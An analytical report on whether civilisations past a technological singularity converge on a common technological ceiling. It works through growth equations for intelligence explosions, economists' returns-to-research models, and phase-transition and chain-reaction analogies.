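# Is the technological singularity a phase transition that ends at a ceiling, or an extrapolation that fails?

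## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes technology change so fast that earlier patterns no longer describe it. One claim about what follows is that a civilisation ten years past its singularity has practically the same technology as one a million years past its own. This report calls that claim age equivalence. It is narrower than the question most writers on the subject ask, which is whether and when a singularity will come.

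The argument is that superhuman machines would do research very quickly and that there is a limited amount to discover. They would therefore soon discover nearly all of it, and the next 999,990 years would add almost nothing.

People who think about alien civilisations usually assume that older ones are much more advanced. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, expect other civilisations to be considerably more advanced than ours because Earth is a latecomer among rocky planets. Age equivalence is compatible with this, since humanity has not had its singularity yet (or is at most in the middle of it). It denies only that technology keeps growing with age after the singularity. This matters for an old puzzle in science fiction, where humans and aliens often meet as rough equals. *Doing the Math Aliens and Advanced Tech in Science Fiction* (2018) notes that rocky planets began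 to form about ten billion years ago, while most of our advanced technology is less than a century old. A century is one hundred-millionth of that span, so if technology keeps growing with age, equals should almost never meet. Age equivalence would make such meetings unsurprising between any two civilisations safely past their singularities, because they would have the same level of technology.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

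The word "singularity" entered this discussion in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Ulam wrote that history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

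Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted both men but treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had meant only normal progress. Vinge expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was a science-fiction writer, and he said that because of this prospect, his colleagues' most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

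The term "technological singularity" covers at least two ideas. One is runaway improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and capability grows rapidly as a result. "Intelligence explosion" refers only to this idea. The other is a date past which people today cannot foresee events. The mathematical sense of the word adds a third idea, a finite-time singularity, which is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings and remarked that few people, if any, find literally infinite progress plausible. He also complained that the word had led critics to assume that the whole subject rests on a mathematical infinity, and to dismiss it as unphysical.

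Age equivalence requires runaway improvement, or at least some sudden change that marks a starting point. It is hard to reconcile with a limit to prediction, because it is itself a bold prediction about what lies beyond that limit. The two can perhaps coexist. A contributor to the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued that physics lets us rule out some things, such as faster-than-light signalling, even in a world whose details we can't foresee. On that view, we might know the limits of what anyone can build without knowing what anyone will choose to build. But a reader who takes Vinge's limit strictly cannot also hold that the two civilisations match. Age equivalence excludes infinite progress, because if capability has no upper bound, there is no level at which the younger civilisation can catch up.

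### Two asymptotes

An asymptote is a line that a curve approaches ever more closely. Writers on the singularity use the word in two opposite senses, and comparing three kinds of growth helps distinguish them.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If capability doubles every twenty years, it keeps doubling at that rate and never becomes infinite or levels off. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor. If the first doubling takes twenty years, the next ten, the next five, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into forty years. On a graph, the curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a vertical line at year forty, called the vertical asymptote. The Principia Cybernetica Web describes several trends of this kind as reaching a "point of infinite speed" in the first half of the 21st century, but adds that no actual infinity will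 occur, only a fundamental transition.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, is fastest at its midpoint, and then slows as it approaches a level it never passes. On a graph it makes a stretched S, and that level is a horizontal asymptote, which here stands for a technological ceiling. Erickson (2015), in *How Asymptotic Would Asymptotic Be?*, used the idea to ask why no aliens have visited us. In his "asymptotic technology", which doesn't require a singularity, science speeds up after the first discoveries and then slows, because most of what can be found has been found and each further discovery takes more effort.

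"Near the asymptote" can mean that progress is about to become extremely fast or that it has nearly stopped. Age equivalence is about the second situation, though a civilisation might go through the first for a while on its way there.

Having a ceiling is also not enough, because the civilisation must approach it quickly. Suppose that, after the singularity, the gap between a civilisation and its ceiling halves every year. After ten years, less than a thousandth of the original gap remains, and a million more years can close only that remainder. If the gap instead halves every thousand years, the civilisation closes less than one per cent of it in ten years, while the million-year-old civilisation has closed practically all of it. The ceiling and the shape of the curve are the same in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first because the rate is higher.

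### Who first made the claim?

The figures "ten" and "a million" have no clear author and are best read as illustrative round numbers. The parts of the argument are older and easier to trace. In 1986 the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler imagined a self-repairing spacesuit that AI systems could design in a morning and have built by the afternoon. In the same chapter of *Engines of Creation*, he warns that much will remain impossible. He writes that humanity has far to go before it reaches the limits of the possible, "yet limits exist". But he doesn't infer there that fast design would soon bring us to those limits. Vinge does mention a million years, but he means that developments people had expected in "a million years" (if ever) would probably happen within the next century. He is predicting that progress will speed up, and he doesn't say there that it will end.

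Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, came closer by proposing that we work out how fast intelligent civilisations approach the limits set by physical law, and use the answer to picture what aliens may be like. A passage in Sandberg's overview comes closer still. He suggests that if the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge might follow a logistic curve. The singularity would then be the curve's midpoint, a "historically very brief" passage from a pre-technological state to "a maximally advanced state". Applied to two civilisations of different ages, this is nearly the whole of age equivalence. But Sandberg offers it as one model among many, and "historically very brief" could cover several centuries.

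### Four premises

Put as an argument, the claim depends on four things:

1. *Transition.* A civilisation passes through a sharp change, after which its technology improves far faster than before.
2. *Ceiling.* There is a level of capability that further research cannot pass.
3. *Speed.* The civilisation gets practically all the way to that level within about a decade of the change.
4. *Equality.* Two civilisations with the same technology are equal in whatever respects the comparison was supposed to be about.

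If the first three hold, civilisations would have the same technology. The fourth is included because people seldom care about a list of known techniques for its own sake. They want to know, for example, which civilisation would win a fight, or whether they should expect to see one from Earth.

The premises can each fail independently, but they are easy to mistake for a single claim because one picture of the future can make all of them look true.

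The first part of the claim is that there is a transition, but technology might have a ceiling that ordinary research approaches without any dramatic event, as in Erickson's account. If that ceiling is far away, "ten years past the singularity" has no meaning, because there is no event to count from. If it is close to our current level, a society ten years into the plateau would have the same technology as one a million years into it, without any singularity. Vinge himself described a plateau in which nobody manages to automate design work, hardware levels off, and machines never "wake up". He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. A low ceiling therefore favours age equivalence, and evidence that technology is levelling off would count against an intelligence explosion without undermining the sameness of old and young civilisations.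 However, Vinge's plateau comes from the limits of unaided designers, and superhuman minds would break through it, so it is a ceiling only if such minds never appear, even in a million years.

The claim also requires a ceiling. Drexler's first law, in *Drexler's Law*, is that physical technology "evolves toward limits set by physical law", and Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, starts from the premise that physics constrains intelligent beings whatever their culture or technology. Few would dispute that. Cold Takes' *Most Important Century* gives a more concrete reason to expect present trends to end, which is that the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms for economic growth at today's rate to last another 10,000 years. But a limit on the size of an economy differs from a limit on what anyone knows how to do, and Sandberg (2009) concedes that an upper limit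 is less obvious for knowledge and culture. If they have none, a sharp transition makes matters worse for the claim, because faster research puts an older civilisation further ahead. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* forecasts something like 300 years of technological growth in a decade. A civilisation that kept up that pace for a million years would make thirty million years' worth of progress at the present rate.

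The same forecast shows that rapid progress can still leave a civilisation far from a ceiling. Three hundred years of progress in a decade would be a singularity by most people's standards, but how much remains to be found is a separate question. If the ceiling is 3,000 years of ordinary progress away, reaching it at that pace takes a century, and after ten years a civilisation has covered a tenth of the distance. Arguments for a ceiling rarely include a timetable. Technological maturity usually means having nearly all the capabilities that physics and available resources allow, and the best-known argument that civilisations will reach it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states that civilisations will *eventually* obtain every capability that physics allows, provided they don't stop trying. Someone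 could accept this and still think that a civilisation ten years into such rapid progress has most of its discoveries ahead of it.

Finally, equality can fail even if all the other conditions hold. Two civilisations may know how to build the same machines, but one may have had a million years to build them and spread. Sandberg's logistic model allows for this, since other forms of value might still grow after knowledge levels off. The definition of technological maturity obscures the problem a little because it refers to available resources, which a civilisation can keep acquiring over a million years.

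### The charge against explosion models

The most common objection is that the intelligence explosion is an artefact of models in which progress accelerates smoothly and without limit. The economist Robin Hanson gives a clear example of such a model in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. An engineer repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, and the task stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes, so each round takes a little less time than the one before. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take 101 months, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in under nine years.

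Hanson thinks the assumption is wrong, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose steadily for a century without speeding up. Computers made engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) did not accelerate, since the design problems also got harder. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, questions a different assumption, that human programmers are by far the main bottleneck in building better machines. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that any one method runs out of potential, but argues that exponential growth then continues through a shift to a new method. A critic will ask why there must always be a new method to shift to.

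These objections challenge the transition and its speed, but not the ceiling or the equality premise. If anything, they support a ceiling, because we should expect research to get harder as the easy discoveries run out if the stock of discoveries is finite. It is a mistake to accuse a defender of age equivalence of assuming unlimited progress, because half of the defender's claim is that progress has a limit.

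The defender does have to make a more delicate assumption, that research stays very fast until hardly anything is left to find and the difficulties Hanson describes don't slow it down much earlier. Erickson's civilisations instead slow down over the whole upper part of the curve, and because discovery is partly a matter of luck, they can make a large advance after many generations without progress. An old civilisation might well have made a few such advances when a young one has made none.

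The infinity alone is not enough reason to reject the transition. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain mathematical singularities, which physicists take to mark where a theory stops applying, and they keep using the theory elsewhere. A growth model could likewise be right about a period of very rapid change and wrong about the end of it. This doesn't tell us what happens after the model breaks down. There could be a ceiling, a collapse or a return to slower growth, and only a ceiling would make the two civilisations alike.

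## Do models of an intelligence explosion assume progress without limit?

Most models of an intelligence explosion use the same equation or a close relative of it. If A is the level of AI technology, then

dA/dt = k·A^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant. In an intelligence explosion, a higher level of technology, A, makes research faster, and the exponent p determines how much faster.

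Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.05 a year, so AI technology initially improves by 5% a year whatever p is. If p is 1, it keeps improving at that rate forever, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. For example, if p is 2, A grows by 5% a year when A is 1, 10% when A is 2 and 20% when A is 4, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

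| Exponent | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 16.6 years | 23.4 years | 33.1 years | 46.9 years | never |
| p = 1 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | never |
| p = 2 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | after 20 years |

The last row shows hyperbolic growth, and its doubling times add up to 20 years. The solution is A = 20/(20 − t), where t is time in years. A is 2 at year 10, 20 at year 19 and 2,000 about four days before year 20. At year 20 the formula divides by zero, which is the finite-time singularity.

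An exponent above 1 makes the date finite but not necessarily near. When A starts at 1, the wait is 1/(k(p − 1)), or 200 years if p is 1.1 and 2,000 years if p is 1.01. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive the same expression as an upper limit on the wait for any process that grows at least this fast. They also show that no such date exists if p is 1 or less and k stays bounded.

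The charge of unlimited progress fits at least one of these models quite well. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI. He assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence starts 100 times ahead. AI catches up after ten years and starts designing itself. From then on p is 2, and A becomes infinite a little over two years later. Kendiukhov knows that physics limits AI, but he leaves the limits out because he thinks they are so high. He doesn't expect A to become infinite. He uses the vertical asymptote to date a change in how AI develops, and he offers these numbers only as an illustration.

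### What does it take to reach infinity?

A power of A is only one way to describe the feedback. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks how much of the behaviour comes from that choice. He replaces k·A^p with f(A), which can be any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of A. The time needed to gain a small amount of A is that amount divided by the speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

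t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

A finite-time singularity occurs if t* is finite and progress never stops before then. In the example above, the integral is 20 years when p is 2. With exponential growth it is infinite, because there are infinitely many doublings and each takes 13.9 years.

Acceleration alone does not pass this test. Ord's example is dA/dt = A·log A, which gives double-exponential growth, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. With a constant of 0.05 in front and A starting at 2, the first three doublings take 13.9, 8.1 and 5.8 years, the tenth takes 1.9 years and the hundredth takes about ten weeks. The doubling times shrink toward zero roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but the sum of that series eventually exceeds any number, so A is finite at every date. It reaches 2^100 (a number with 31 digits) after 92 years and 2^1000 (302 digits) after 138 years.

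Ord thinks the equation could be realistic if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same form, partly because Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. So the best-known advocate of a technological singularity thought a mathematical one unlikely. Accelerating growth in data also need not lead to a mathematical singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the measure would never become infinite.

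These models don't need progress to be smooth, contrary to another of the critics' claims. The test depends only on the total time, so progress can be slow over one stretch and fast over another. Small irregularities in f usually make no difference as long as f stays above zero.

In practice, progress comes in steps: researchers train a system, use it to help develop the next one, and repeat. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, A can't become infinite at a finite date, because only finitely many generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount. A can still grow fast enough that most people would call it an explosion. If the p = 2 rule is applied once a year instead of continuously, A is only 9.6 at year 20, when the continuous version becomes infinite, but it is about 2,000 at year 25, over 200,000 at year 26 and over two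 billion at year 27.

Step-by-step improvement can reach infinity in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, however much each generation achieves. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers double in speed every two years and then take over the work of speeding themselves up, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. When generation times shrink like this, even a fixed gain per generation is enough. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, because some minimum time has to pass before an improvement is ready. He therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case. The critics are right to suspect an artefact, but it comes from assuming feedback without delay,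 and a bumpy curve based on that assumption would have the same flaw.

Some infinities are harmless because they come from the choice of measure. A system that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. If a system stopped failing altogether, its number of tasks per failure would be infinite, but its success rate would only be 100%, so the same event is a vertical asymptote on the first measure and a ceiling on the second. Jafari and colleagues allow for something similar by defining a singularity to include both the case where capability becomes infinite and the case where capability reaches a finite level at which its *rate* of improvement becomes infinite. A model of the second kind doesn't involve unlimited capability, but it still requires feedback without delay.

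### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to include Hanson's point that people make the easiest improvements first. It goes back to a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. If R stays the same, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, so this model has diminishing returns from the start.

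An explosion is possible only because better AI also increases R. If R rises in proportion to A^η, the equation becomes the one at the start of this section, with p = 1 + λη − β. Progress accelerates by itself if λη is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λη/β

is greater than 1. This is the returns parameter, which is the number of times that the output of AI research doubles for each doubling of the total research put in. If r is 1.2, a doubling of research makes AI about 2.3 times as productive, which more than pays for the next doubling. If r is 0.8, it makes AI only 1.7 times as productive, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

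Since p − 1 = β(r − 1), both numbers cross 1 together, but p can be much closer to 1 than r is. If β is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then p is 1.1, which with the earlier constants puts the infinity 200 years away. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that this report calls p.)

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single returns parameter hides an important assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

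Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do. He then asks when a software-only explosion could occur, meaning an acceleration that sustains itself with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. In this model, AI can improve in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing does on the tasks AI can handle, and in capability, which is the share of tasks it can handle.

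Neither kind of improvement is enough by itself. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster while everything waits for the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and there is no growth in the amount of AI labour. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own returns parameter:

- for efficiency, r_E = λη/β
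- for capability, r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here μ is how quickly the human-only share of tasks shrinks as A rises, and σ (between 0 and 1) is how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. An explosion requires both parameters to be above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates. Tadepalli estimates that r_E is very close to 1.

β appears in the denominator of both conditions. So this model doesn't ignore the fact that ideas get harder to find, since the faster they do, the harder it is for either kind of improvement to keep up.

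Tadepalli's model allows unlimited progress because he assumes that η, μ and β are the same at every level of technology, so that a relationship estimated from recent AI progress still holds when A is a million times higher. If both conditions are met, A becomes infinite at a finite date in his model too. Ord points out that, throughout this family of models, diminishing returns that follow a power law can slow progress but can't stop it. He regards this as a by-product of a simple formula. Economists have left a ceiling out of their equation without showing that technology has none, and an equation with a ceiling is easy to write.

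### The same equation with a ceiling

The usual way to cap exponential growth is to subtract a term that starts very small and grows faster than the rest, which gives the logistic curve. Ord suggests the same treatment for any f:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

The second term hardly matters while f(A) is much smaller than K, and it cancels the first when f(A) equals K, where progress stops. K is a limit on f and not on A itself. To put the ceiling at A = 1,000,000 in the p = 2 example, where f(A) = 0.05·A², K has to be 0.05 × 1,000,000², or 50 billion. The equation is then

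dA/dt = 0.05·A²·(1 − x²), where x = A/1,000,000

The part in brackets shows how much the ceiling slows progress. When A is 1,000, it reduces the speed by one part in a million. It takes off 1% when A is 100,000, 25% at half the ceiling and 98% at 99% of the ceiling. Leaving out a term worth less than a thousandth of a second, the time in years at which A reaches a given x is

t = 20 − (1/x − artanh x)/50,000

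where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that is close to zero for small x and becomes infinite as x approaches 1. The table compares these times with those in the original equation.

| Level of A | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 days before year 20 | 0.6 seconds later |
| 100,000 | 105 minutes before year 20 | 104 minutes before year 20 |
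| 500,000 | 21 minutes before year 20 | 15 minutes before year 20 |
| 990,000 | 11 minutes before year 20 | 17 minutes after year 20 |

The ceiling removes the infinity but leaves almost all of the preceding 20 years unchanged, so the objection that nothing can grow to infinity has little force against the rest of the curve. Ord similarly says that hyperbolic growth might fit for only a short time and still fit over a very large range of capability. The same arithmetic makes it hard to predict where growth will end. If the ceiling were a billion instead of a million, A would reach 1,000 less than a second earlier, and nobody could measure the difference. A perfect record of the first 19 years would therefore tell us almost nothing about the height of the ceiling.

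Taken literally, the capped equation also strongly supports age equivalence. A goes from 50% to 99% of its ceiling in about 32 minutes, and the remaining million years add only 1%. But the equation includes no delays. When A is 1, a doubling takes ten years. When A is 500,000, it takes about ten and a half minutes, ignoring the ceiling's effect. Every part of the research, including the training runs, experiments and any building work, would have to go half a million times faster than it did at the start.

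Even a modest delay changes this. A takes about 20 doublings to grow from 1 to a million. Suppose that each generation of AI doubles A and that no generation can take less than a month. The first seven doublings still take just under 20 years, as before, but the last 13 take 13 months instead of eight weeks. For this reason, Ord expects an explosion to have phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a speed that human researchers set. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, becomes exponential again at a much higher rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and finally levels off. The length of the last two phases depends on real-world delays that none of these equations include.

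The equation also favours a quick finish because it keeps research fast until very little is left to find. A defender of age equivalence has to make this same delicate assumption. At half the ceiling, progress still runs at three-quarters of its uncapped speed. Ord also allows any other dampening term that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f, and one that took effect earlier would make the approach to the same ceiling take longer.

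### Is the growth assumption supported?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) raises an objection that doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite. He asks why we should believe that growth will stay fast long enough to take AI several orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off, so evidence that AI is improving quickly now is not enough. He cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad says that such growth is extraordinary, that we should initially give it a low probability, and that its defenders haven't produced the evidence to raise that probability. He doesn't say that it is physically impossible.

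One of the defenses he examines is Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, which turns I. J. Good's idea into an explicit argument. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, so each generation of machines can improve on itself by at least as large a proportion as the last one did. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption and says that attacking it may be the most promising way to resist the argument.

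In his own example, a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations there are. If each generation instead improves by 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is weak, because a single comparison from the 1930s or 1940s is little support for a claim about 49 generations. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, while the difference in what they designed was enormous (a computer, compared with nothing important). Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns hold up over a long process. He adds that many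 of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing machines. Both objections seem right.

However, Chalmers has a better reply to the charge that he assumes unlimited progress. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over a limited number of steps that add up to superintelligence. He accepts that known physics rules out an infinite version, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

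Some of Thorstad's more specific reasons for doubt are stronger than others. The first is that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by using vastly more labour and money. Thorstad argues that even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

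Ideas for improving chips have become harder to find, but the gains from them also compound. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while progress kept its pace, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, which gives about 21 doublings over the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of components, which corresponds to a returns parameter, r, of about 5. This shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1, so Thorstad's best-documented example of diminishing returns doesn't by itself count against acceleration. The example also doesn't show that chips could drive an explosion, because faster chips would have to lead to proportionately more research, and factories take years to build.

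His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the last tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli's model gives the same tenfold limit on research output, even with unlimited computing power, if AI does nine-tenths of the research tasks and no task can make up for another. With the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limit rises to about 370 times, and it holds for as long as people have to do the remaining tenth. For an explosion to continue, that share has to keep shrinking toward zero. Tadepalli infers that it will from the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Thorstad could fairly reply that this inference makes the same growth assumption about a different quantity.

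He also argues that large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, performance improved roughly linearly while computing power grew exponentially. These examples are a good reason not to treat hardware as a measure of intelligence, but it is less clear what they show about growth. Ord notes that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same improvement is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Chalmers concedes that his own argument likewise works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others.

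Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's complaint about generalising from a single point. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on f over its whole range, so measuring part of the range can't confirm that it will. Such a measurement can't rule it out either, because a slow stretch can come before a faster one. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against it. Without better evidence, what we should believe depends mostly on how much growth someone predicts, since a hundredfold rise needs far less support than a trillionfold one.

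This makes Thorstad's objection more serious for age equivalence than for Chalmers. Chalmers's argument requires growth to last only until machines are far more intelligent than people, whereas age equivalence requires it to last until technology has nearly reached its ceiling. If the ceiling is a trillion times the present level, a hundredfold rise covers only a sixth of the necessary doublings. A civilisation could have an intelligence explosion, stall, and still be far behind one that had a million years to overcome the same obstacle.

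The objection that progress can't be unlimited refutes a literal infinity, but hardly anyone defends one. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call infinite output in finite time physically impossible but still think that advanced AI could speed up economic growth towards 20–30% a year, about ten times the historical rate. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a similar position against the philosophical critics, arguing that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that AI systems could credibly improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. Progress doesn't have to accelerate continually to be very fast. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, we would get a decade of progress every year.

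The critics' arguments about infinity therefore do not rule out a large but finite rise. Whether one will happen depends on the returns to research and the delays between generations. The capped equation shows how an explosion could reach a ceiling, but it is not evidence that technology has one or of where it would be, because the modeller chooses the ceiling's value, K.

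## Is the singularity a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

In the growth equations, AI progress can keep speeding up by itself only when the returns parameter r is above 1. Some writers call the change at r = 1 a phase transition. Physicists generally reserve that term for an abrupt change in the behaviour of a whole system when a controlling quantity passes a threshold.

### Boiling water and hot iron

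At ordinary pressure, water boils at 100°C, turning into steam that takes up about 1,700 times as much room. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that someone can turn up or down. Density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, and it drops abruptly at the boiling point. As the water boils, it absorbs a lot of heat without getting hotter, and liquid and steam exist side by side.

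Iron becomes magnetic in a different way. Its atoms act like tiny magnets, and in very hot iron they point in random directions, so their effects cancel. Below a sharp threshold at about 770°C, they begin to line up. The order parameter is the magnetisation, which is zero above the threshold and rises from zero without a jump as the iron cools below it. Near the threshold, even a weak outside field produces a large magnetisation, and the ratio of magnetisation to field grows without limit as the temperature approaches the threshold.

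Strictly, only an infinitely large system can have a true jump or a perfectly sharp threshold. The density of a finite amount of water is an average over all the ways its molecules could be arranged, and the weight of each arrangement changes smoothly with temperature, so the average does too. A cluster of a hundred molecules passes from liquid-like to vapour-like behaviour over a range of temperatures. In a litre of water, which has about 3 × 10^25 molecules, that range is too narrow to measure, so physicists can treat the litre as infinite. AI research is more like the cluster, because it has only a handful of leading laboratories.

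### A threshold for research

In an intelligence explosion, the control parameter could be the strength of the research feedback, and the order parameter could be the acceleration that progress sustains by itself. Suppose each improvement to AI leads to m further improvements on average, each of which leads to m more. Counting the original one, the total is 1 + m + m² + m³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the process stops after 100 generations.

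| m | Total, unlimited generations | Total, 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63 |
| 1 | no finite total | 100 |
| 1.01 | no finite total | 170 |
| 1.1 | no finite total | about 138,000 |

With unlimited generations, the total behaves like the sensitivity of iron near its threshold. With 100 generations, the total rises steeply but smoothly, with no break at m = 1. The same blurring occurs in a small cluster of molecules.

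In the economists' model, m is the returns parameter r. If people and chips arrive from outside at a steadily growing rate, feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of AI technology by 1/(1 − r). AI technology that would improve by 10% a year without feedback would eventually improve by 20% a year if r were 0.5, and by 100% a year if r were 0.9.

The simple model also has a good order parameter, the probability that one improvement starts a chain that never dies out. If the number of further improvements follows a Poisson distribution with mean m (the usual choice for independent chance events), this probability is zero up to m = 1, then about 18% at 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. It climbs from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does. So if an intelligence explosion is a phase transition at all, it is more like iron becoming magnetic than water boiling.

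Nuclear chain reactions follow the same arithmetic. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, and m is the average number of these that split another nucleus. When m is below 1, every chain dies out. At 1 the reaction is critical and holds steady, and above 1 it grows. The uranium is the same on both sides of the threshold, and moving a control rod a few centimetres can be enough to cross it. The growth rate depends on the time between one fission and the next, and Ord took the term "generation time" partly from this field.

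A chain reaction also ends. A reactor uses up its fuel, so m falls and eventually drops below 1 unless the operators compensate. In a bomb, the heat blows the core apart, and the neutrons escape while much of the fuel is still unused. A runaway process can therefore stop because it has nothing left to consume or because it has destroyed the conditions it needed. We can't infer which will happen, or how much fuel there was, just from knowing that it became critical.

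### What crossing the threshold would look like

The closest counterpart for AI is a model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), where Burtsev defines a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. He takes the gain in research productivity that an improvement could bring, multiplies it by the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment into the next system, and divides by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements amplify over successive generations if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below.

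The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists among the objections to a singularity that its proponents often put the critical threshold near human intelligence, for no evident reason. Burtsev's model answers this objection because its threshold depends on the whole research process and need not fall at any particular level of capability. More money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so progress can be fast below the threshold and slow just above it.

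The crossing is hard to see because the rate at which small gains amplify passes smoothly through zero. Even with unlimited research effort, that rate can't exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the feedback delay. If the reproduction number is 1.1 and an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, a small gain takes at least 3.6 years to double.

The table gives his main scenarios. Capability is measured on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the frontier of the current research paradigm), and he places artificial general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The peak reproduction numbers follow from his formula. He chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, so the years are not forecasts.

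| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

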